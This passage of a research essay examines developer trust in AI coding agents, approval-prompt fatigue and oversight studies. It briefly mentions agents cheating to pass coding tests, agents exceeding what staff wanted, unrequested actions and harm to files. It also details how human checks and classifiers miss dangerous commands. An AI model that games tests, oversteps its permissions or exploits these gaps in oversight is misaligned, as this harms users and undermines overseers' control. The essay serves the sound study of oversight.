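In the Wu survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, although 63% found at least half of the supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Developers who more often received plausible but incorrect output were less likely to think agents were worth the money, and the same was true of ten of the other eleven problems the survey covered. More reliable agents may therefore spread partly because they seem more useful, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of reliability from that of perceived usefulness.

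People can badly misjudge how useful an agent is, though. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. On average, they overestimated its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

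The tools used in that trial are now outdated. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. A METR pilot from November 2026 compared two of Anthropic's models.

| Study | People | Result with AI, or with the newer model | 95% confidence interval |
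|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | 16 developers | Tasks took 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later trial | 10 developers from the first trial | Tasks took 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| Later trial | 47 new developers | Tasks took 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |
| November 2026 pilot | Users of Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 | Fable 5 users needed 4.4 hours to match 8 hours with Opus 4.6 | Not comparable with the trials |

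METR considers the second trial's estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The people and tasks that AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Participants who worked on something else while an agent ran also had difficulty reporting their time.

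These refusals are good evidence of perceived usefulness, because people gave up money by refusing. Developers' expectations also seem to have had some basis. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

The pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same job, which was to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 progressed about 1.8 times as fast as those with Opus 4.6. The pilot had no group working by hand, so it can't measure the total benefit of AI, but it suggests that a newer model can make a large practical difference on at least one task. The 19% slowdown was measured with models several generations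 old, so it is out of date as an estimate of the effect of today's agents.

Even if AI now helps developers more, there may well still be a gap between how much it seems to help and how much it measurably does. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher may build a dashboard ten times faster than by hand, but the dashboard may add very little to the project.

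The same respondents estimated a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025, a month in the middle of the trial that measured a slowdown. The trial involved different people and a different question, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier mismatch, reported lower gains than any other group. METR also looked at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work from two, and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value.

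A developer can be right about how much time an agent saves them but overlook the extra time colleagues may need to review its work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the gains only partly carried through to finished software. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of code updates needed revisions, and reviewers left more comments.

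## What does research on technology adoption predict?

Before AI agents existed, management researchers studied why office workers take up software and found that perceived usefulness mattered most. Engineering psychologists studied when plant operators leave a machine in control and found that this depends heavily on trust. These findings are compatible because taking up a tool and leaving it in control are different decisions, and a developer who lets an agent run unattended has made both.

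### Why people take up software

The term "perceived usefulness" comes from the technology acceptance model, which Davis (1989) tested in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. In this model, two beliefs determine whether people use a program. Perceived usefulness is the belief that it would improve their work, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would be "free of effort" (*Technology Acceptance Model*). Davis developed six questionnaire items for each belief and tested them in two studies, with 152 users and four programs in total.

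| Belief | Correlation with current use, as users reported it (Study 1) | Correlation with future use, as users predicted it (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so usefulness shared about 40% of its variation with current use, and ease of use shared about 20%. These shares overlap, and Davis's regressions suggested that ease of use may work through usefulness, because people get more out of a program that takes less effort.

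An agent that stops every ten seconds to ask permission takes effort to use, so the model predicts that people will find it less useful and look for a way around the prompts. In the model, reliability affects use only to the extent that it makes the agent seem more useful or easier to use.

In 2003 Venkatesh and colleagues combined this model with several rivals into a unified one. It kept close equivalents of usefulness and ease of use, and added social influence and facilitating conditions. Social influence is whether the people who matter to a user think that person should use the system. Facilitating conditions are the support a user can count on, such as training and compatible equipment. For a coding agent, they might include a ready-made sandbox or a generous usage limit. The model fits product defaults less well because it explains use by people's opinions, and someone who keeps a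 default may have no opinion about it.

The main objection to both models is that researchers usually test them with self-reports, asking the same person how useful a program is and how much they use it, often in the same questionnaire. Someone enthusiastic about computers may give high answers to both questions, and someone who already uses a program every day may call it useful to justify the habit. If general enthusiasm accounted for half the variation in each answer, the two would correlate at 0.5 even if usefulness had no effect on use.

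One remedy is to record what people do, as *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* did with an email system. Researchers studying AI tools have been slow to adopt this method. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) discusses a recent review of 25 studies on how software developers adopt AI tools. Every empirical study in the review relied on surveys, interviews, focus groups or one-off laboratory tasks.

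The objection weakens the evidence for the models, but the models don't require users' beliefs to be accurate. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and such a mistaken belief can drive adoption as well as a correct one.

A researcher could also apply the models to auto-approve, treating the setting as the new technology. Its usefulness would be the time it saves, and social influence would be whether colleagues have switched it on. But even a strong correlation between the perceived usefulness of auto-approve and its use would not show whether use follows perceived usefulness or reliability. A developer who expects the agent to damage the database won't think auto-approve improves their work, so their answer about usefulness already reflects how reliable they think the agent is. The researcher would need to ask separately how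 often people expect the agent to fail, then test which answer better predicts the settings they choose.

### When operators hand over control

Plant operators' choice between manual and automatic control is closer to the decision to leave an AI agent unattended. In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. The researchers introduced faults and tracked the operators' trust and choice of control. Trust fell after faults and recovered only gradually. Lee and Moray described this with a "trust transfer function", in which current trust depends on earlier trust as well as recent events.

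A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this matters for agents. Suppose each run moves a user's trust one tenth of the way towards the latest outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

new trust = 0.9 × old trust + 0.1 × latest outcome

If a new model suddenly makes the agent more reliable, trust rises halfway to its new average level in seven runs and 90% of the way in 22. If autonomy follows trust, it would therefore rise smoothly after a launch, but for a user who starts five runs a day, most of the rise would be over in less than a week. Trust can't explain an increase that takes months unless it changes much more slowly than this.

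This kind of trust also barely depends on how often rare failures happen. A run from 50 runs ago has only about half a percent of the weight of the latest one, so the user is in effect judging the agent on its last few dozen runs. Their trust will be close to its maximum almost all the time, whether the agent fails once in 500 runs or once in 5,000. That difference decides whether checking is worthwhile for the $10,000 job in the break-even model, where skipping the check makes sense only if the agent fails in fewer than 0.2% of runs.

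Whether people use automation depends on their confidence in their own skill as well as their trust in the machine. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, used four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant to compare operators' trust in the controllers with their confidence in their own manual skill. Lee and Moray published a paper under the same title in 1994. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016) summarise the result in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, writing that people often forgo automation when they are more confident in doing the task themselves than they are trusting of the machine. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the same comparison to model when people delegate to AI. Two people who trust an agent equally may therefore rely on it to different degrees if one is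 more confident in their own ability.

This would suggest that skilled developers hand over less work to coding agents, since they have the most confidence in their own work. But in Anthropic's data, experts give the agent more to do with each prompt than novices do, and experienced users are more likely to auto-approve. Skilled users may trust the agent more because they get better results from it. A more basic reason is that the plant operators chose between doing a job themselves and leaving it to the machine, whereas a developer can also let the agent do the job and then check it.

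Confidence in one's ability to find and repair errors matters for that choice, and it can make checking more or less likely. A developer who is good at spotting mistakes gains more from each check, but one who is sure of being able to repair any damage later has less to lose by not checking. In the break-even model, skill at spotting mistakes raises d, the share of failures caught, and skill at repair lowers L, the loss from a failure that nobody catches.

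Lee and See (2004) reviewed this research in *Trust in Automation* and treat trust as an attitude that affects reliance but doesn't fully determine it. They call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to what *Humans and Automation* (1997) calls misuse, or over-reliance, and too little leads to disuse. Lee and See also ask how finely people distinguish between levels of capability when they trust automation, and whether they trust particular functions or the machine as a whole.

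That last distinction is hard to act on with coding agents when permissions cover a whole session. Even a developer whose trust is well calibrated for each kind of work will give the agent too much freedom for some tasks or too little for others.

The link between trust and reliance also appeared in other simulated plants, where operators mostly used the controllers they trusted and monitored them less. *The dynamics of trust* found that people divide work with human partners in much the same way, though trust made less difference. Reliance is still difficult to predict. *Humans and Automation* lists workload and risk as further influences, and warns that these influences interact and that people differ greatly, as the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues did.

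### Errors people see and errors they miss

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people often choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, so their reliance doesn't always match the algorithm's record. Participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do based on their applications. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

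Even small errors can put people off an algorithm, but a chance to intervene can restore their sense of control (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026, *Choose Your Agent*). An interrupt button might therefore make developers more willing to leave an agent unattended, even if they rarely press it.

People can be unforgiving of algorithms and also rely on them too much, because they react to the failures they notice. For example, one agent might fail in 20% of runs, always by crashing, with each crash costing the user $10 in lost time. Another might fail in only 5% of runs, at a cost of $200 each, with the user noticing one failure in five. The user would see failure rates of 20% and 1%, so the crashing agent would seem far worse, even though its failures cost an average of $2 per run and the other agent's cost $10. A user who goes by visible failures will check the crashing agent too much and the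 other too little.

Trust can therefore rise faster than reliability if developers fix the obvious errors first. It can even rise because an agent has started to behave worse. For example, an agent that cheats to pass a coding test will probably earn more trust than one that admits it can't fix a bug.

The effect of algorithm aversion on the use of coding agents is less certain. Dietvorst and colleagues let people choose human forecasts over an algorithm's with no extra work, but a developer who gives up on an agent has to write the code. Some developers turned down METR's second trial because they didn't want to work without AI, which doesn't look like aversion. Going back to approving each step takes less work than writing the code, so a bad failure might affect permission settings more than it affects use. Wu and colleagues found a link between knowing of incidents and approving actions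 without close review, but they surveyed people only once, so their finding can't settle the question.

### How a command-line agent spread at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill and colleagues avoided the problem of self-reports by using telemetry from Microsoft, where they work. In early 2026 the company gave tens of thousands of engineers access to command-line coding agents. The adoption study covers GitHub's Copilot CLI from 5 January to 29 April. Because the researchers knew who had access to the tool, they could tell people who ignored it from people they had failed to observe.

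The best predictor of whether an engineer would try Copilot CLI was whether colleagues had used it in the previous two weeks.

| Compared with engineers who had no such colleagues, or who wrote no pull requests | Odds of trying the tool | Odds of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of the wider group under the same manager's manager used it | 216% higher | 66% higher |
| The engineer's own manager used it | 82% higher | 22% higher |
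| A quarter or more of the engineer's usual code reviewers used it | 54% higher | Similar rise |
| The engineer created two or more pull requests a week beforehand | 34% higher | 31% higher |

An increase in odds differs from an increase in probability. If 2% of engineers without such colleagues tried the tool in a given week, odds 216% higher would mean that about 6% of engineers with such colleagues tried it.

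The analysis compared engineers in the same week and broad division, so a new model or a company-wide campaign can't explain the difference. The tool's general failure rate can't explain it either, because everyone had the same tool. This makes the study some of the best evidence that social influence affects the spread of agents.

This doesn't prove that colleagues persuade each other, though. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that similar engineers tend to work together, so a whole group may adopt the tool because it suits their work. Managers who use the tool may also tell their teams to use it. And someone who watches a teammate finish a migration in an hour learns something about how useful the agent is, and a little about how reliable it is. That impression may well be too favourable if people mostly share the runs that worked.

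An engineer counted as having kept the tool if they used it on at least five of the first 14 days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that keeping it depended more on how much code engineers were already producing than on their seniority or years at the company. That fits the usefulness explanation, since someone who writes more code has more occasions to use an agent. But use by the wider peer group was associated with a larger increase in the odds of keeping the tool than coding activity was, so the social effect seems to continue after the first try. Engineers who had used Copilot in their code editor had up to 83% higher odds of trying the command-line version than those who hadn't. But with a familiar tool to go back to, they had 12% to 15% lower odds of keeping it.

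Engineers who adopted Copilot CLI or Claude Code also got more done by at least one measure, merged pull requests. The researchers used the output of engineers who had never used either tool to predict what early adopters would have produced without the tools. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of April. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false starting date in October, they found no effect, as expected.

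However, engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, and those who did may have had more to deliver that spring. Pull requests also vary in value, and each one takes a reviewer's time. Chen and Stratton found that review became more of a burden after firms adopted agents. Microsoft sells AI tools and owns GitHub, so it benefits commercially from a favourable result. The gain was 25% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI, compared with 11% for Claude Code, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that people may have used the two for different tasks.

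None of these figures measures unattended use. An engineer who approved every command counts the same as one who let the agent run commands without approval, and the study doesn't report permission settings. Colleagues may pass on their settings along with the tool, or they may tell stories that make people more careful. Telemetry like Microsoft's could show which happens if it also recorded when each engineer first turned on auto-approve and what their colleagues' settings were at the time.

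### When people choose how much to hand over

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports 392 trials in which participants could reject an AI's help, use it but verify the result, or delegate completely. They chose to verify in 59% of trials, rejected help in 29% and delegated completely in 12%.

Participants delegated completely in 45 of the 217 trials (21%) in which they rated their trust as high, but in only three of the other 175 (2%). Few people, then, were willing to delegate a task completely without trusting the AI, even though millions use tools they say they distrust. High trust was not enough by itself, because participants kept some control in 79% of high-trust trials. These results support the research on automation better than they support an explanation based on usefulness alone. They share a weakness with Davis's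 studies, though, because the same person supplied both the trust rating and the choice. They also concern trust, which may not reflect how reliable the AI was.

Usefulness also matters in people's stated preferences. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults, people wanted more automation of a task if they trusted the AI more or expected to save money, and less if they feared losing a source of personal fulfilment. In their comments, they tended to favour letting the AI do much of the work, with a person giving approval or making the final decision.

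Zhu and colleagues ran a bargaining experiment to test whether keeping control is worth what people give up for it. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An adviser proposed a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own move, and a delegate moved for the player, who could not veto the move. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn.

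When players were asked which they would want in future, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. But only access to the delegate seemed to improve results. Groups without AI, from an earlier study, achieved 54% of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate added an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the adviser and 2.6 for the coach. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to players altering or ignoring good advice and falling back on cautious trades that looked even.

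Chance may have inflated the delegate's effect, which weakens the case that people chose badly. The effect was significant before correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.033) but not after (p = 0.10). It was also larger than the 5.8-point advantage that all-AI groups had in simulation, even though people in the delegate games made over half of the accepted offers themselves.

It is also unclear whether the benefit came from delegating. Offers that the adviser helped to write created almost as much value as the delegate's, at 3.20 per accepted trade compared with 3.29. Offers that players made without AI differed more, creating 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the adviser games. Zhu and colleagues think the delegates' good offers improved trading for everyone. If so, part of the benefit of delegating went to other players, and someone who cared mainly about their own winnings had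 less reason to delegate. Players may also have given the delegate the turns they found hard. The AI took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider its advice.

Programmers also showed a preference for control. For *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students solve programming problems in April and May 2025. The students worked with GitHub Copilot, which they used regularly, and with OpenHands, a coding agent that was new to them. They completed 60% of tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. On the tasks they got right, they spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with OpenHands and 25.1 with Copilot. Many still preferred to keep using Copilot, and 55% said they understood Copilot's output better.

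The students preferred the tool that was less useful by the study's measures, which a simple explanation based on usefulness doesn't predict. But they may have valued understanding the code, which those measures left out, or simply liked what they knew. Agents in early 2025 were also far weaker than today's, and heavy use since then suggests that any reluctance to use them has faded. Chen and colleagues had every student use both tools, so the study doesn't show how much work the students would have chosen to delegate or how closely they would have watched it.

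People can be quite good at deciding when to rely on AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 expert quiz players with 16 AI agents in 24 matches. Players decided whether to hand a question to the AI before seeing its answer, and whether to adopt answers they had seen. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. Players missed 3.7% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion, and followed the AI into error in 1.5% of cases. They did much worse when the AI agreed with a wrong answer they already had in mind, and the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for settling disagreements. Quizzes also have clear right answers, so it is far easier to learn when to trust an AI in a quiz than in work where a mistake can stay hidden for months.

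Much of this research has people choose between control and delegation, but the timing of checks also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes. The agents asked for confirmation either only at the end or at intermediate points chosen with a decision model to save time. People finished 13.5% faster with the intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them. An early check can stop an error before the agent builds on it, so it may prevent a larger loss for the same effort. Developers who turn off permission prompts may therefore object more to their timing than to being asked at all. However, the participants' task was to monitor the agent, and someone with five other agents waiting might not welcome even a well-timed interruption.

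## How much checking is left when people still approve each action?

Manual approval protects a project only if the person answering the prompts would refuse a bad request, and people can stop reading requests without changing any setting.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

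Most requests may be harmless, so the 97% approval rate alone can't show that many users click through by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. For example, two users could each see 1,000 prompts, five of them dangerous. One reads them all and refuses the five dangerous ones and another 25 that don't suit the task. The other reads none but stops the agent 30 times at random to add an instruction. Both approve 97% of prompts, but the first stops every dangerous command, while the second has an 86% chance of stopping none.

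The trend is just as ambiguous. In March Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93%. Users may have become less attentive since then, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests, which would raise the approval rate even among people who read every request in full.

The 39% figure for plans shows that users push back when they have something worth reading. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, before work begins, and rejecting it is a normal way to steer the agent. But many of these rejections are presumably about taste or design, so the figure doesn't measure how often people catch something dangerous.

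People who check one thing carefully may not check another. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who made sure to review most or all of the agent's code often let at least one kind of action through without looking at it closely. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. People may check less than they report. Interviews with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that users can describe lapses in their oversight but may not recognise one while it is happening. To measure how much people still check, researchers have to show them a request that the researchers know is dangerous.

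### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic tested this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers who knew it only as a coding study. Partway through each session, in an environment set up for the study, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

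People refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's head-to-head figures imply the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A person who checked only what the classifier let through would have caught 6 of 116 commands, about 5%. At this level of attention, adding human review to the classifier would have raised the total caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

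Testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These figures correspond to d, the share of failures that a check catches in the break-even model. If answering 40 prompts takes $10 of a developer's time and a missed failure costs $200, the prompts pay for themselves at d = 13.6% only if more than 37% of runs fail. At d = 5%, they would break even only if every run failed. Approving prompts without reading them takes less time but provides almost no protection.

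With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger problem. Testers had no code of their own at stake and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any harm. A developer asked to approve a command that would run on the company's database has more reason to read it. But developers could also check less than the testers did, because people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual, and some developers, by Anthropic's account, face hundreds of prompts a day.

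Anthropic also sells the product that contains the classifier, and it published the result a week before making auto mode the default. The choice of commands could have favoured the classifier, since clearly dangerous commands may be easy for software to recognise. The March version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of those cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch some of them. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

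The test also included only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In March the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work at Anthropic, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%. The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

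In three experiments by other researchers, people caught far more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed over 40,000 plays of a browser game about approving commands.

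| Experiment | Share of requests that were unsafe or beyond the task | Share of these that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| Wauters's game | About 34% | About two thirds |

The experiments used different people and different requests, so the table isn't a controlled comparison. The lowest rate, 13.6%, comes from the only experiment in which dangerous commands were rare and nobody had been told to look for them, although those commands were meant to be obvious. Real work resembles that experiment more than the game, so the 13.6% may be a fair indication of how little people detect when they expect nothing to go wrong, though it is a poor estimate of how much they can detect.

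In Wauters's game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. A developer who blocked more than a fifth of safe commands would get much less out of the agent.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

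Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every level of severity.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions only, so if the flags pick out risky sessions well, serious harm must be far less common in ordinary sessions. The comparison also depends on how often each mode gets flagged. If there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 100 manual sessions and 300 auto-mode sessions were flagged, serious harm would turn up in about six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. This could happen if, for example, the safety systems tended to flag sessions in which the classifier had blocked something, because many of those would have ended without harm.

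Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems, so anyone who follows this advice will do their most dangerous work in manual mode. Manual sessions may also have had allow-rules so broad that no one saw the harmful command. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

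### Why people stop reading

The simplest mechanism is habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that is repeated without consequence. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. Hossain and colleagues cite a study in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. Permission prompts encourage the same inattention, because a disastrous request looks much like a trivial one and approving almost always turns out fine.

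The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is consistent with habituation. It also counts against the idea that people relax only as agents become more reliable, because the testers' agent did not improve between the first prompt and the fiftieth. The testers also learned little about its safety, since by the 3/n rule, 50 harmless requests in a row show only that fewer than about 6% of requests are dangerous. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If people who click quickly tended to see it later, the group with 50 or more prompts would have been less careful from the start.

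Other work also draws attention away from checking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Developers are in this position whenever they answer email or instruct a second agent while the first one runs. Someone with five agents open could therefore miss more than someone with one, even if both have seen the same number of approval prompts.

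*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how monitoring becomes harder for people as automation improves. Designers of industrial plants automated whatever they could and left people to handle the rest, which mostly meant watching for rare failures. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it, and operators won't monitor a system closely once it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

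Operators also lose the skills they need when something goes wrong. Knowledge fades when people don't use it, and some of it develops only through practice with feedback. Bainbridge noted that manual operators arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no such preparation. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most investment in training.

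A coding agent is easier to supervise than a chemical plant in one respect: it waits for an answer, so the developer can take ten minutes to investigate a request. But they still need to know enough to recognise when a request needs investigating. A developer who hasn't written a database migration in a year, and has spent the past half hour on something else, may not see what is wrong with the command they are asked to approve.

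Even an alert expert may lack the information needed to judge an action. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send a report to that auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the raw invoices. A user who sees only the pending action can't tell that anything is wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on auto-approve, and in 31 the prompts didn't make the effect on the files clear (a few reports are in both groups). People who submit such reports aren't a random sample of users, but laziness doesn't explain the 31 cases.

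### Better prompts, and rules set in advance

Better approval prompts should help if missing information is part of the problem. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt, with 20 volunteers each. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events reduced it to 33%. The fourth version organised the same facts around the consequence of the action, for example by pointing out that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. People who saw it approved 24% of unsafe requests, although the improvement over the version with the log could be due to chance.

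The median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth version and 16 with the ordinary prompt, which adds up to about 28 extra minutes a day at 100 prompts. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (86%, compared with 92%). A detailed prompt may well be worth these drawbacks for a few serious actions, but if it appeared before every command, people would probably stop reading it too.

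People can also decide in advance. Yan compared three designs in a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned task, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

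| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The main reason was that they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put the decision off until the prompt appeared, and then they usually said yes. Participants had just approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Seventeen of the 35 participants approved at least one action they had said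 beforehand the assistant should never take.

This complicates the fatigue explanation. The group with rules saw fewer prompts than the group asked to approve every action, but approved a larger share of the unrequested actions. So showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to make them read the rest. The second group's results also suggest this, because the model had flagged every unrequested action and people still approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked every action it referred to people, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also three that the task needed.

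Yan's participants had no real money or messages at stake, and the simulated day took only a few minutes. Some of the unrequested actions were also mild. In the group that had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and allowing that is hardly a failure of oversight. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules, though the result was similar among earlier recruits. The study doesn't show why this group approved more. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well they are protected.

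### Watching instead of approving

However, experienced users may have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. In the usage data, they interrupt agents more often than beginners do, although they approve fewer actions. This might be a better use of attention, because someone who follows the whole run could see the agent put raw invoices into a report, which a single approval prompt would not reveal. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary.

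But 40% of the same respondents said they let agents run with little active monitoring, so at least 9% do both. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they could rely on a glance or on reviewing the result. That is reasonable for a two-minute edit but riskier when a run lasts longer than half an hour, the limit Bainbridge gives for how long people can stay vigilant.

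Monitoring is also harder than approving in one way, because the person has to notice a bad command and stop it before it takes effect, whereas an approval prompt holds the action until somebody answers. Better displays could help, but they can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which tested an interface that helped people find errors faster but also gave them false confidence.

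Interruption counts can't show whether monitoring works. A convincing test would measure the share of known dangers that people stop. Researchers could recruit consenting developers who are working on their own projects and randomly assign them to approve each action or to monitor the run. At a random moment, the agent would appear to attempt something dangerous, but the action would be harmless. The researchers would count how many people stopped it in time and, separately, how many found and reversed it afterwards. They could also vary the number of agents each person was running. If they split a sample the size of Anthropic's into two groups, they could probably distinguish a detection rate of 14% from one of 20%.

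The fake dangers would have to be rare, or people would become as alert as the players in Wauters's game. Bainbridge also warned that artificially raising a system's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Monitoring might well do better than approval in such a test, because approval sets a low standard. If people who approve each action catch 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, those who monitor would do twice as well by catching 10%, but they would still miss 90%.

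## Do accidents, employers and regulators tie autonomy to reliability?

People who miss nine in ten dangerous commands will discover some of them only when something breaks. Accidents could make up for weak supervision if users, employers or regulators respond by giving agents less freedom.

### A deleted database at Replit

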